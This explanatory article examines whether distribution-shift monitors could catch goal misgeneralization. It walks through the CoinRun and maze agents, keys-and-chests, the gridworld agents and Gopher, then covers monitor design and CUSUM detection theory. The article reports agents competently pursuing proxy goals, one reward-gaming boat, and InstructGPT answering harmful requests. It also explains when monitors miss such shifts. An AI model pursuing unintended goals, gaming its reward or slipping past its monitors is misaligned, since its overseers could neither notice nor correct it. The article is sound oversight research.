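# Can distribution-shift monitors catch goal misgeneralization before it causes harm?

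## What is goal misgeneralization, and what does a distribution-shift monitor watch?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays competent when conditions change but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. A distribution-shift monitor is a program that raises an alarm when the data reaching a deployed system stop resembling its training data. Because goal misgeneralization appears when conditions change, such a monitor could help catch it, depending on what changed and what the monitor measures.

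### The agent that runs past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and a numerical reward makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. Software generates many different levels, so the agent cannot rely on a memorized route and must learn to run and jump in general. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

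The experimenters then put the coin at random reachable places. The agent ran and jumped as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end, where there was no longer anything to collect.

The intended goal here is to get the coin, which is what the agent is rewarded for in training. The proxy goal is to go right, which earned exactly the same reward in training because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a proxy goal more generally as one for which the best behavior is much the same as for the true goal in most training situations, but radically different in some new ones. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, in which the two goals require different actions. The original training set had no such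 situations, so the reward, though correct in every level, gave the agent no reason to learn one goal over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often.

Saying that the agent "pursues" a goal describes its behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure as occurring when a system in a new setting has the abilities that the intended goal would require, but its behavior fits some other goal. This definition does not require the system to have desires or an inner representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues add a formal test, which compares how well goal-directed and undirected processes explain the agent's path. Descriptions of an agent's goal can be wrong, and experiments can correct them. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the ordinary CoinRun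 tests about equally well, so Langosco's team built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The more familiar problem is a capability failure, in which the agent fails to pursue any goal competently in new conditions. In their slides on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues produce one by changing the contrast of the agent's input images. When Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

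In toy mazes, agents made orderly choices outside their training conditions, though nothing in training had required them to. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colors and shapes, then offered them 276 different pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had met in training. They gave each object a single score per agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. On pairs held back from the fitting, the predictions were right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

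### Why competence makes it worse

Langosco and colleagues argue that a clumsy agent risks only accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this on a small scale with an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles, collecting penalty after penalty. It finished with a reward far below zero, while an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have finished with 0 or 1.

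Some remedies for clumsiness may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to actions and a learned estimate of how much reward each outcome brings. If the reward estimate is biased, a better model of the world helps the agent pursue the wrong outcomes more competently.

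Incompetence can still be dangerous. A self-driving car that freezes on a motorway can kill people without pursuing any goal, while the CoinRun agent that pursues the wrong goal only misses a coin. The argument is about how much harm misgeneralization could do as agents become more capable. The difference between the two failures also matters for detection, because an incompetent agent shows its supervisors obvious signs of trouble and a misgeneralizing agent may show none.

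### When the reward itself is wrong

People often confuse goal misgeneralization with reward misspecification, in which the designers wrote a reward that fails to capture what they wanted. The best-known example of misspecification is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the agent also received reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and under that reward the best policy was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

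The score tells the two failures apart. The circling boat does very well on the reward that its designers wrote. The CoinRun agent, once the coin has moved, does badly on its own training reward. (The vocabulary invites confusion: works on reward misspecification, such as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), use "proxy" for the flawed reward that the developers supply, while a proxy goal in the present sense is something the agent picked up from a correct one.)

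A shift monitor can't catch the boat's failure, because the boat goes wrong on its own training track, with no earlier change in the data to detect. In CoinRun, there was a change to detect before the agent went wrong. This is the basic case for monitoring, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists anomaly monitoring among the potentially promising research directions against misalignment.

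### The parts of a monitor

A shift monitor has four parts: reference data, a score, a threshold and a response. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight monitors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, and its setup shows all four parts.

The reference data were 30 recorded flights under normal conditions. The score is a number, computed at each step of a new flight, that should rise as the flight departs from the reference. One of the simplest is the Mahalanobis distance,

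z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the current state of the craft (its position, speed, tilt and so on), μ is the average state in the reference flights, and Σ records how much those states vary and how they vary together. With a single measurement this is just the squared number of standard deviations from the average. The threshold is the score at which the alarm goes off, and for most of the eight monitors Mittag and colleagues set it at a high percentile of the scores from normal flights. As for the response, they mention deferring, intervening or reverting to a safe controller. Elsewhere it can be much slower. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), has a self-driving car hand control to its driver. In commercial machine learning, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), an alert prompts an investigation,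 a repair to the data pipeline or a retraining of the model.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing that matters has changed. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of normal scores causes a false alarm on about 1 in 100 normal steps, or about five over a normal flight of 500 steps. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

An agent's actions help determine what it encounters next, as Mittag and colleagues point out, so the agent can partly cause a distribution shift itself. This complication does not arise for ordinary classifiers, which receive their images from outside.

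### One input at a time, or a stream

Monitors come in two kinds. An out-of-distribution detector checks each input, such as an image or a state, on its own to see whether it looks unlike the training data. A stream monitor accumulates evidence over many inputs. It may compare a window of recent data with the reference data, or keep a running total of small deviations and raise an alarm when the total grows large.

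Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both kinds on aerial photographs, with drones in mind. They trained image classifiers on one collection and then tested them on another. The shift lowered one classifier's accuracy from 98% to 84%. Six detectors that judged single images took about 0.15 to 4 milliseconds each, but they separated the old photographs from the new ones only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77.

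Detectors are usually compared by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen shifted image a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this also means that a detector can score well and still be useless in practice. The best of the six detectors, which used the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 0.77. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the shifted images, it also flagged 85% of the ordinary ones. If 10 images in 1,000 came from the new source, the detector would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 845 ordinary images.

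The stream monitors did better when they had enough data. Almansour and Tonguz used windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and larger windows generally raised the share of shifts detected, though one statistical test did well even with 16. Larger windows also delay detection because they take longer to fill. The reported timings exclude this wait, which depends on the camera. At one photograph a second, a window of 64 takes more than a minute to fill.

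A monitor that adds up a signal over time also needs a suitable signal. Mittag and colleagues tested CUSUM, a classic running-total method designed for sustained shifts. Although most of the faults were sustained, it averaged an AUROC of 0.495 over nine kinds of fault, no better than guessing. The best monitor they compared, which learned to predict the craft's next state and used its prediction errors as the anomaly score, averaged 0.874.

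### What kind of change

Researchers usually sort shifts into two types. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but contain the same kinds of things. In a semantic shift, new kinds of things appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that works by day, which faces a covariate shift when it has to work at night and a semantic shift when a bicycle appears in its input for the first time. Yang and colleagues define the two types formally, with X as the input and Y as its label. Covariate shift changes the distribution P(X) but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes P(Y) and, with it, P(X).

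An agent has no labels in this sense, so the terms have to change slightly. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, such as a noisy camera, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

The moved coin doesn't fit either type well. Coins, walls and monsters were all there in training, running and jumping work as they did, and the images look the same apart from a few pixels. Strictly speaking, this is a covariate shift, because no training image had a coin in mid-level and so P(X) has changed. But the term suggests a change like nightfall, and here the change is in the relation between two familiar things, the coin and the end of the level. A monitor built to detect darkness or bicycles may not be particularly sensitive to that.

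### Four conditions for a useful alarm

A monitor can prevent harm from goal misgeneralization only if four conditions hold together.

1. The shift must be visible to the monitor. The data that the monitor receives have to differ measurably from the reference data, in the respect that separates the two goals. This can fail even when a human spots the change at a glance. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested detectors on a CoinRun agent and found signs that the agent's internal activity did not represent the coin at all.

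2. The alarm must be distinguishable from alarms about harmless change. Deployed systems meet new backgrounds, new users and new weather all the time, and most of it does no damage. A harmful shift is one that makes the system do worse at what its users want. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds the alarm on that idea: it goes off when the system's average error rises too far above its level under normal conditions. A monitor that receives only inputs has no error to consult.

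3. The alarm must come in time. Trinh's agent could ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take, and it mostly asked at the far right wall, with the coin already behind it. How much time there is varies enormously. Almansour and Tonguz mention fast-flying drones that may have to process everything within milliseconds.

4. Someone or something must act on the alarm, and must know what to do. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues the help came from a second agent, which had trained on levels with the coin in random places. Few operators will have an expert like that waiting for a situation that nobody foresaw. The fallback is often to stop, which costs little in a video game and is no option for an aircraft in flight.

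## What changed in the documented cases of goal misgeneralization?

The documented cases of goal misgeneralization involve widely different kinds of distribution shift, and whether a monitor can detect a shift depends on its kind. In some cases the agent encountered an object or layout that never appeared in training, while in others only the proportions of familiar elements changed. Continuing to measure reward after training would have exposed several of the failures almost immediately.

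### Familiar objects in new places

In the experiment most similar to CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a new computer-generated maze each time, always with the cheese in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent still went to the upper right corner rather than to the cheese. This changes the image very little, because the small picture of the cheese only moves to a different square and the walls already vary from maze to maze.

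In a simpler version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the differences between mazes can be counted, because the agent receives a 15-by-15 grid of yes-or-no entries, in several layers, instead of a picture. Moving the cheese switches one entry off and another on. Two ordinary training mazes differ in far more entries because their walls are laid out differently. A detector that added up differences would therefore rate the harmless variation in the walls above the change that matters. A detector with separate statistics for each entry would do much better, since in the strictest version of the experiment the entries for cheese outside the corner were never on during training. The same shift can therefore be very hard or very easy to detect, depending on how the monitor represents it.

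The shift in the "cheese on a dish" maze is harder to detect. In training, the cheese and a dish share a square, and the failure appears when the two are separated and the mouse heads for the dish. Each object's position is familiar, but the distance between them is new, so a monitor that checks each position separately would miss the change.

The mouse can still reach the cheese when it is moved outside the region used in training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco's networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the upper right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy: the distance from the cheese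 to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the cheese was outside its training region would always be right that the input had changed, but in most of these mazes the mouse would have reached the cheese anyway.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels they examined track the position of the cheese. These channels are grids of numbers that the network computes about halfway through its processing. When they raised a single number in one of these 11 grids, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. By contrast, Trinh and colleagues found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal activity did not represent the coin at all. Agents that fail in similar ways may therefore have quite different internal activity.

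Good performance in training gives no warning of goal misgeneralization. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) repeated the maze experiment with cheese regions of various sizes. The agents trained with their method earned the full training reward of 10 at every size, including the smallest, where the method did not help the mouse find cheese elsewhere. They conclude that goal misgeneralization is hard to detect because it requires testing the agent on data that differ greatly from the training data. For the maze, that is an overstatement if "greatly" refers to the input, because a small difference can be enough if it is in the right respect.

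One way around the problem is to inspect the agent instead of its data. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that a person can read, unlike a large neural network. The agent learned to cross a small grid where the goal was always at the top right and the lava was always in the same place, and reading the tree revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

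### Color or shape

The other maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues tested an agent on new objects. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze, and then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. Excluding mazes where the red line was in the way, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects.

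A detector that scores single images should have its best chance here, since no training image contained a gem or a red object shaped like that line. But *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, which made line objects vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have had only one object to choose in a fair number of the original test mazes. A monitor attached to the agent's own input would have missed the same objects.

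So Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects stay visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many chose the line and others the gem. This is because computers store an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid, and training gives it no reason to favor one. Agents that had learned to use the green grid then followed the green line. Given a choice between a red line and a green line in a maze without background textures, the agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. The choice between red and green lines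 accounted for only a little over half of the variation in how agents chose between the gem and the red line.

All 100 agents faced the same test mazes, so a detector that compared the test images with the training images would have given much the same result for each agent, even though the agents pursued different things. In another batch of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The data shifted in every case, but the effect on behavior depended on chance differences in training that the data don't show.

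Color does not always have the stronger influence. Brown and Young's maze agents also had to choose between unfamiliar pairs of objects, and shape generally affected their choices more. Many of the agents were trained in two stages, first to reach one object and then another, and features of the first object still attracted them after the second stage. A monitor that took its reference data only from the latest stage would therefore omit some of the training that shaped the agent's goals.

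### Familiar things in new proportions

In the keys-and-chests game, Langosco and colleagues changed only the ratio of keys to chests between training and testing. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sound policy. In the test, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

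None of the objects in the test games are new, and the maze looks ordinary, but counting the objects would reveal the change. A training game starts with k keys and 2k chests, and the agent can open at most k chests, so there are always at least as many chests left as keys on the floor. The first image of a test game shows more keys than chests. A monitor that counts objects could flag this immediately, while one that measures overall similarity between images might need many games to detect that keys had become more common, or might never detect it.

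Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by making the game longer. In their monster gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys an attacking monster and is used up in the process. One agent trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth having. In games of 200 steps, the monsters eventually run out. The agent kept collecting shields when it should have switched to apples, unlike an agent that had trained on the long games. Boards without monsters were rare in training and common in the test, so a monitor that tracks statistics over the input stream could have detected the shift. Counting steps would also have worked, since the agent had never trained past step 25.

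In the tree gridworld, also by Shah's team, the agent causes the shift itself. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continually, with no separate test phase and no resets. At first it chops so clumsily that the forest stays full, so the goals "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" lead to the same behavior. Then it becomes skilled and cuts down nearly everything. It earns almost nothing for a long time, until the trees recover and it learns restraint. Reward is a poor early signal in this case because it rises while the agent is getting better at depleting the forest, and the number of standing trees falls before reward does.

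These cases fit what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which distinguishing situations make up a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the levels in deployment. In the original CoinRun, α = 0, but the definition also allows larger values. If rewards are scaled so that the most an agent can earn in a level is 1, an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most α on average in training, because the two goals call for the same behavior in all the other levels. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, the agent with the wrong goal can therefore pass when α ≤ ε.

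Their experiments support this. With ordinary training, the failure persisted in the cheese-in-the-corner maze and in a version of keys and chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing ones. For the cheese on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent it. So an agent can train on the same situations in which it later fails, some of them many times, and still learn the wrong goal. A detector that flags only situations absent from training would miss these cases. Only the frequency of the situations changes, so a monitor can detect the shift only by tracking how often they occur over a stream of inputs.

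### Changed rules and changed partners

Langosco and colleagues changed the rules of CoinRun by letting their agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. In training, the coin beside the wall had ended the level, so the agent had never been past the wall. A monitor that predicts the next state from the current one is well suited to detecting when the agent passes through a wall that used to be solid.

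The agent has two learned parts, an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, yet the actor kept walking. A monitor could raise an alarm when an agent walks away from the states where its critic's estimate is highest. Such a monitor would not have helped with the moved coin, because the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate across 950 images from various stages of the levels.

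When Shah and colleagues gave their sphere-visiting agent a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, they changed almost nothing that a single image could show. The spheres, the obstacles and a moving partner were all there as before, and the agent couldn't tell the right order by looking. The reward, however, clearly showed that the order was wrong. The agent received the previous step's reward as part of its input, but its training had given it no reason to act on that information, and it followed the partner regardless. A monitor that watched only the reward could have raised the alarm after a few spheres.

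Shah's team found a mild example in DeepMind's language model Gopher. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which it had to evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Each sample had two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three, but when there were none it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. A simple program that checked whether the expression contained letters would have detected the change in the input, and one that compared the number of questions with the number of unknowns would have detected the failure itself.

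They also offer InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, as a possible case because it gave informative answers to harmful requests. This case is doubtful because OpenAI had asked its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the reward may have favored such answers. If so, the behavior would be an example of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization.

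### Which signal would have shown the failure?

Neither Langosco's team nor Shah's ran shift monitors on these agents, so the last column below is inferred from each experiment's design.

| Case | What changed | Visible size of the change | Most direct signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved cheese | The cheese left the upper right corner | One small object in another square | Reward; or a single input, if the monitor tracks the cheese |
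| Cheese on a dish | The cheese and the dish separated | Two familiar objects, now apart | Reward; or a single input, if the monitor tracks their distance |
| Yellow gem or red line | New objects replaced the yellow line | Two small objects, sometimes lost when the image shrinks | Single input |
| Keys and chests | The ratio of keys to chests reversed | No new object, only different numbers | Stream statistics; or a single input, if the monitor counts |
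| Permeable wall | The end wall stopped blocking the agent | Little until the agent enters the wall | Single input, at the moment of passing through |
| Monster gridworld | Games became eight times as long | Boards without monsters became common | Stream statistics, or a clock |
| Tree gridworld | The agent's skill thinned the forest | Gradual, with no new object | Stream statistics; reward drops only later |
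| Misleading partner | The partner took a wrong order | Almost none in a single image | Reward |
| Needless questions | The expression had no unknowns | A few characters | Single input, or a count of questions |

Reward appears in the table less often than one might expect, given that low reward is part of the definition of the failure. The trouble is that a monitor needs a threshold, and "low" is undefined. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never say what counts as low reward, and that Shah and colleagues do not formally specify a reference value either. This hardly matters for the misleading partner, since any total far below zero is bad, but it does matter for the shield collector, which still picks up some apples and whose score looks poor only beside what a better agent would have earned.

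Abdel Sadek and colleagues use exactly that comparison, which they call regret:

regret = (best expected return possible in this level) − (expected return of this agent).

Regret distinguishes a misguided agent from a hard level, but calculating it requires knowing the best possible return. A program can compute that return in small mazes. When the experimenters instead estimated it from the highest score achieved on the level during training, the estimates for keys and chests were poor because good scores seldom came about by chance. These estimates were poor enough to undermine their most flexible training method. Outside a game, even the agent's own return may be unavailable, because deployed systems often have no equivalent of the program that computed the reward in training.

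### How far small demonstrations carry

All this evidence comes from demonstrations, mostly in toy worlds. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. Every example in the review came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, some relied on very obvious differences between training and test, and Hadshar found no real-world harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. The cases therefore show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but provide no evidence of how often it does.

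The complaint about crude differences needs some qualification. Moving all the cheese is a crude change for an experimenter to make, but it may alter only two entries in the grid the agent receives as input. The complaint also applies less to the 2025 experiments in which the failure persisted even though a few percent of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, because the test situations were not new to the agent.

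Hadshar raises two further objections. The first is that researchers could observe only behavior, so nobody could say what goal, if any, a system had learned. The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues reported in the same month weaken this objection but don't remove it. They show that the network represents the cheese and partly acts on it, but the evidence comes from a single small network. The second objection is that in realistic settings a wrong goal often makes a system incompetent too. A system that learned to call a tumor malignant when the photograph includes a ruler will diagnose badly on more varied pictures, and developers are unlikely to deploy it. This is a good reason to expect ordinary testing to catch some cases, but it is less reassuring about proxies that hold up throughout testing and fail later.

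More recent demonstrations are larger and better controlled, but those with trained game agents still use small environments. Brown and Young's full set has 298 agents, but they call their maze a deliberately controlled toy setting. They used one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once, relying on the large number of similar training sequences to compensate for the lack of repeated runs. The random seed mattered a lot in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, so retraining might well change what some of Brown and Young's agents prefer.

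## How quickly can the best possible monitor detect a change?

A monitor that watches a stream of inputs needs time to accumulate evidence of a change. Statisticians have worked out how much time the best possible monitor needs, which depends on how often the operators will tolerate a false alarm and how much evidence each observation provides. Their theory began in factory quality control, but it applies to any stream of observations that meets its assumptions.

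### Adding up the evidence

A monitor receives observations one at a time. They are independent draws, from a distribution f0 up to some unknown time and from another distribution f1 from then on. For a game-playing agent, an observation could be one episode (a complete play of one level) or a number calculated from it. After each observation, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for the next.

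Suppose, for now, that the designers know both distributions. They can then give each observation x a log-likelihood ratio,

z = log( f1(x) / f0(x) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. The ratio is positive if x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if x is less probable. Imagine a version of CoinRun in which the coin is away from the right-hand end in 1% of episodes before the change and in 90% after it. An episode with the coin away from the end gets log(0.90/0.01) = 4.50, and one with the coin at the end gets log(0.10/0.99) = −2.29.

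These ratios add up when the observations are independent. If the monitor knew that any change must have begun at episode k, it could total the ratios from k onward and raise an alarm when the total was high enough. It doesn't know k, so it uses the largest total over all possible starting points. This sounds as if it requires storing the whole history, but it doesn't. Each new observation adds the same z to every total, so the largest one stays the largest. The only new candidate is "no change yet", with a total of zero. The whole calculation therefore reduces to one running number:

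W(n) = max( 0, W(n−1) + z(n) ), starting from W(0) = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. This procedure is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Wang and Xie (2022) derive it this way in *Sequential change-point detection* and suggest that it is popular because it needs little computation and memory.

Without the reset at zero, a long run of ordinary episodes would greatly delay detection. In the coin example, z averages −2.22 before the change, so the total would sink to about −2,200 after 1,000 ordinary episodes. After the change, it would climb by an average of 3.82 per episode and take almost 600 episodes just to get back to zero.

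### The limit on speed

Two averages describe how well a monitor performs. The average run length is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of observations from the change to the alarm, including the one that triggers it. Raising the alarm threshold increases both. False alarms come at irregular intervals, so even with an average run length of 10,000 episodes, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 is about 10%.

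The delay also depends on when the change happens and what data the monitor received before it. If W is already high, the alarm comes sooner. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore judged a monitor by its worst-case average delay, which is the average delay for the change time and earlier data that make it longest. For CUSUM, the worst case is earlier data that leave W at zero.

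The evidence per observation is the KL divergence, the average value of z when the data come from f1:

KL(f1, f0) = average of log( f1(x) / f0(x) ) under f1.

In the coin example this is 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82, the rate at which the total climbs after the change. Lorden's result is that, as the required average run length γ grows, the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches

log(γ) / KL(f1, f0).

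*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) sets out the argument. If nothing ever changes, the ratio f1(x)/f0(x) averages exactly 1, so the product of these ratios from a fixed starting point behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If it starts at 1, it has at most a 1-in-M chance of ever reaching M. The total from that starting point is the log of this product, so it has at most an e^(−h) chance of ever reaching h. CUSUM in effect starts a new test of this kind at every observation, and Lorden proved that its average run length is then at least e^h. A threshold of log γ therefore keeps the average run length at γ or more. After a change, the total rises by an average of KL(f1, f0) per observation, so it takes about log(γ)/KL(f1, f0) observations to reach the threshold. The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule can do better in the limit.

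Because of the logarithm, operators can make false alarms 100 times rarer while adding only log(100), or about 4.6, to the numerator. Halving the divergence, however, doubles the delay.

Lorden's result holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986) removed that restriction in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. For any γ, if the threshold gives CUSUM an average run length of exactly γ, no rule with an average run length of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay.

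Other rules sometimes detect a change faster than CUSUM. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated several rules with an average run length of 1,000 and a mean that rose by half a standard deviation. CUSUM had the smallest worst-case delay, but some other rules were faster when the change came later. The proof also covers only a CUSUM that adds up the true log-likelihood ratios of independent observations. It did not apply to the spacecraft experiment by Mittag and colleagues, where CUSUM did no better than guessing, because successive states of the spacecraft depended on each other.

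### One change, three monitors

Suppose three monitors watch the same agent, each set to raise a false alarm about once every 10,000 episodes. The coin then starts to appear away from the right-hand end in 90% of episodes, up from 1%.

One monitor records whether the coin is away from the end. (In the original CoinRun training the figure was 0%, so a single sighting would have settled the matter. The 1% leaves room for occasional misreadings.) It raises an alarm when this happens in two episodes in a row. Let p be the probability of a sighting and E the average number of episodes until the alarm. The first episode always counts. With probability 1 − p it brings no sighting and the wait starts over. With probability p it does, and a second episode follows, which either sets off the alarm or sends the wait back to the start. So

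E = 1 + (1 − p)E + p(1 + (1 − p)E), which gives E = (1 + p)/p².

Before the change, p = 0.01 and the average run length is 10,100 episodes. Afterward, p = 0.9 and the average delay is 2.35 episodes, close to the 2.41 that Lorden's formula gives. The two-in-a-row rule is almost identical to a CUSUM with a threshold of 8.95, since two sightings in a row bring the total to 9.00. Hardly any improvement is therefore possible. Waiting for three sightings in a row would raise the average run length to about a million episodes and the delay to only 3.7.

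Another monitor receives only a noisy score for each episode, such as a measure of how unusual the images look overall. The score has a normal distribution, and moving the coin raises its mean by 0.1 standard deviation. A single episode provides almost no evidence of the change, because the score exceeds its old mean 54% of the time instead of 50%. If x is the score in standard deviations from the old mean, the log-likelihood ratio is z = 0.1x − 0.005. After the coin moves, the mean of z is the KL divergence, 0.1²/2 = 0.005, and its standard deviation is 0.1, which is 20 times as large.

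Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a continuously observed signal of this kind. With D for the KL divergence,

average run length = (e^h − h − 1)/D

worst-case delay = (h − 1 + e^(−h))/D.

A run length of 10,000 requires e^h − h − 1 = 50, so h is about 4.0. The delay is then about 605 episodes, roughly 260 times that of the monitor that checks the coin.

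Episodes arrive one at a time, not continuously, but this hardly affects the detection delay. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses a standard correction by the statistician David Siegmund, which adds 1.166 standard deviations to the threshold before applying the continuous formulas. With this correction, the designers should lower the threshold they set to about 3.9, and the delay stays at 605. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small shifts.

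Lorden's formula gives log(10,000)/0.005, or about 1,840 episodes, which is three times the exact answer. The error comes from setting the threshold at h = log γ, or 9.2. This is safe but higher than needed here, because it allows for a separate chance of a false alarm at every observation. When each observation carries very little evidence, the running total changes slowly, and a stretch of about 1/D = 200 episodes offers only about one such chance. The average run length is therefore closer to e^h/D than to e^h, and a threshold of about 4 is enough. The resets at zero shorten the delay by roughly another 200 episodes by canceling early runs of misleading evidence. Lorden's theorem is still correct, because it keeps D fixed while γ grows without limit. But with D = 0.005, the average run length would have to exceed 10^27 episodes before the true delay came within 10% of the formula. For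 tiny shifts, Ramtin and colleagues replace log γ with log(γμ²), where μ is the shift in standard deviations. That gives about 920 episodes here, about 50% more than the exact answer.

The last monitor receives a score that doesn't change when the coin moves, so f1 = f0, and every z and the KL divergence are zero. Waiting doesn't help, because the sum of the z values stays at zero. Any alarm rule behaves the same whether or not the coin has moved, so an alarm takes 10,000 episodes on average, just as a false alarm does. Ignoring the score and raising an alarm at random once in 10,000 episodes would work just as well. A monitor can have this problem if it reads a learned representation that discards information about the coin.

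No sharp boundary separates the noisy score from the unchanging one. The table gives the exact formulas' results for shifts of various sizes, all with an average run length of 10,000 episodes.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Delay by the exact formulas | Delay by Lorden's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 1,840 |
| 0.05 | 1,480 | 7,370 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 184,000 |
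| 0 | 10,000 | infinite |

For a shift of 0.01, Lorden's formula gives a delay 18 times as long as the wait for a false alarm, but the best rule's delay can't be that long.

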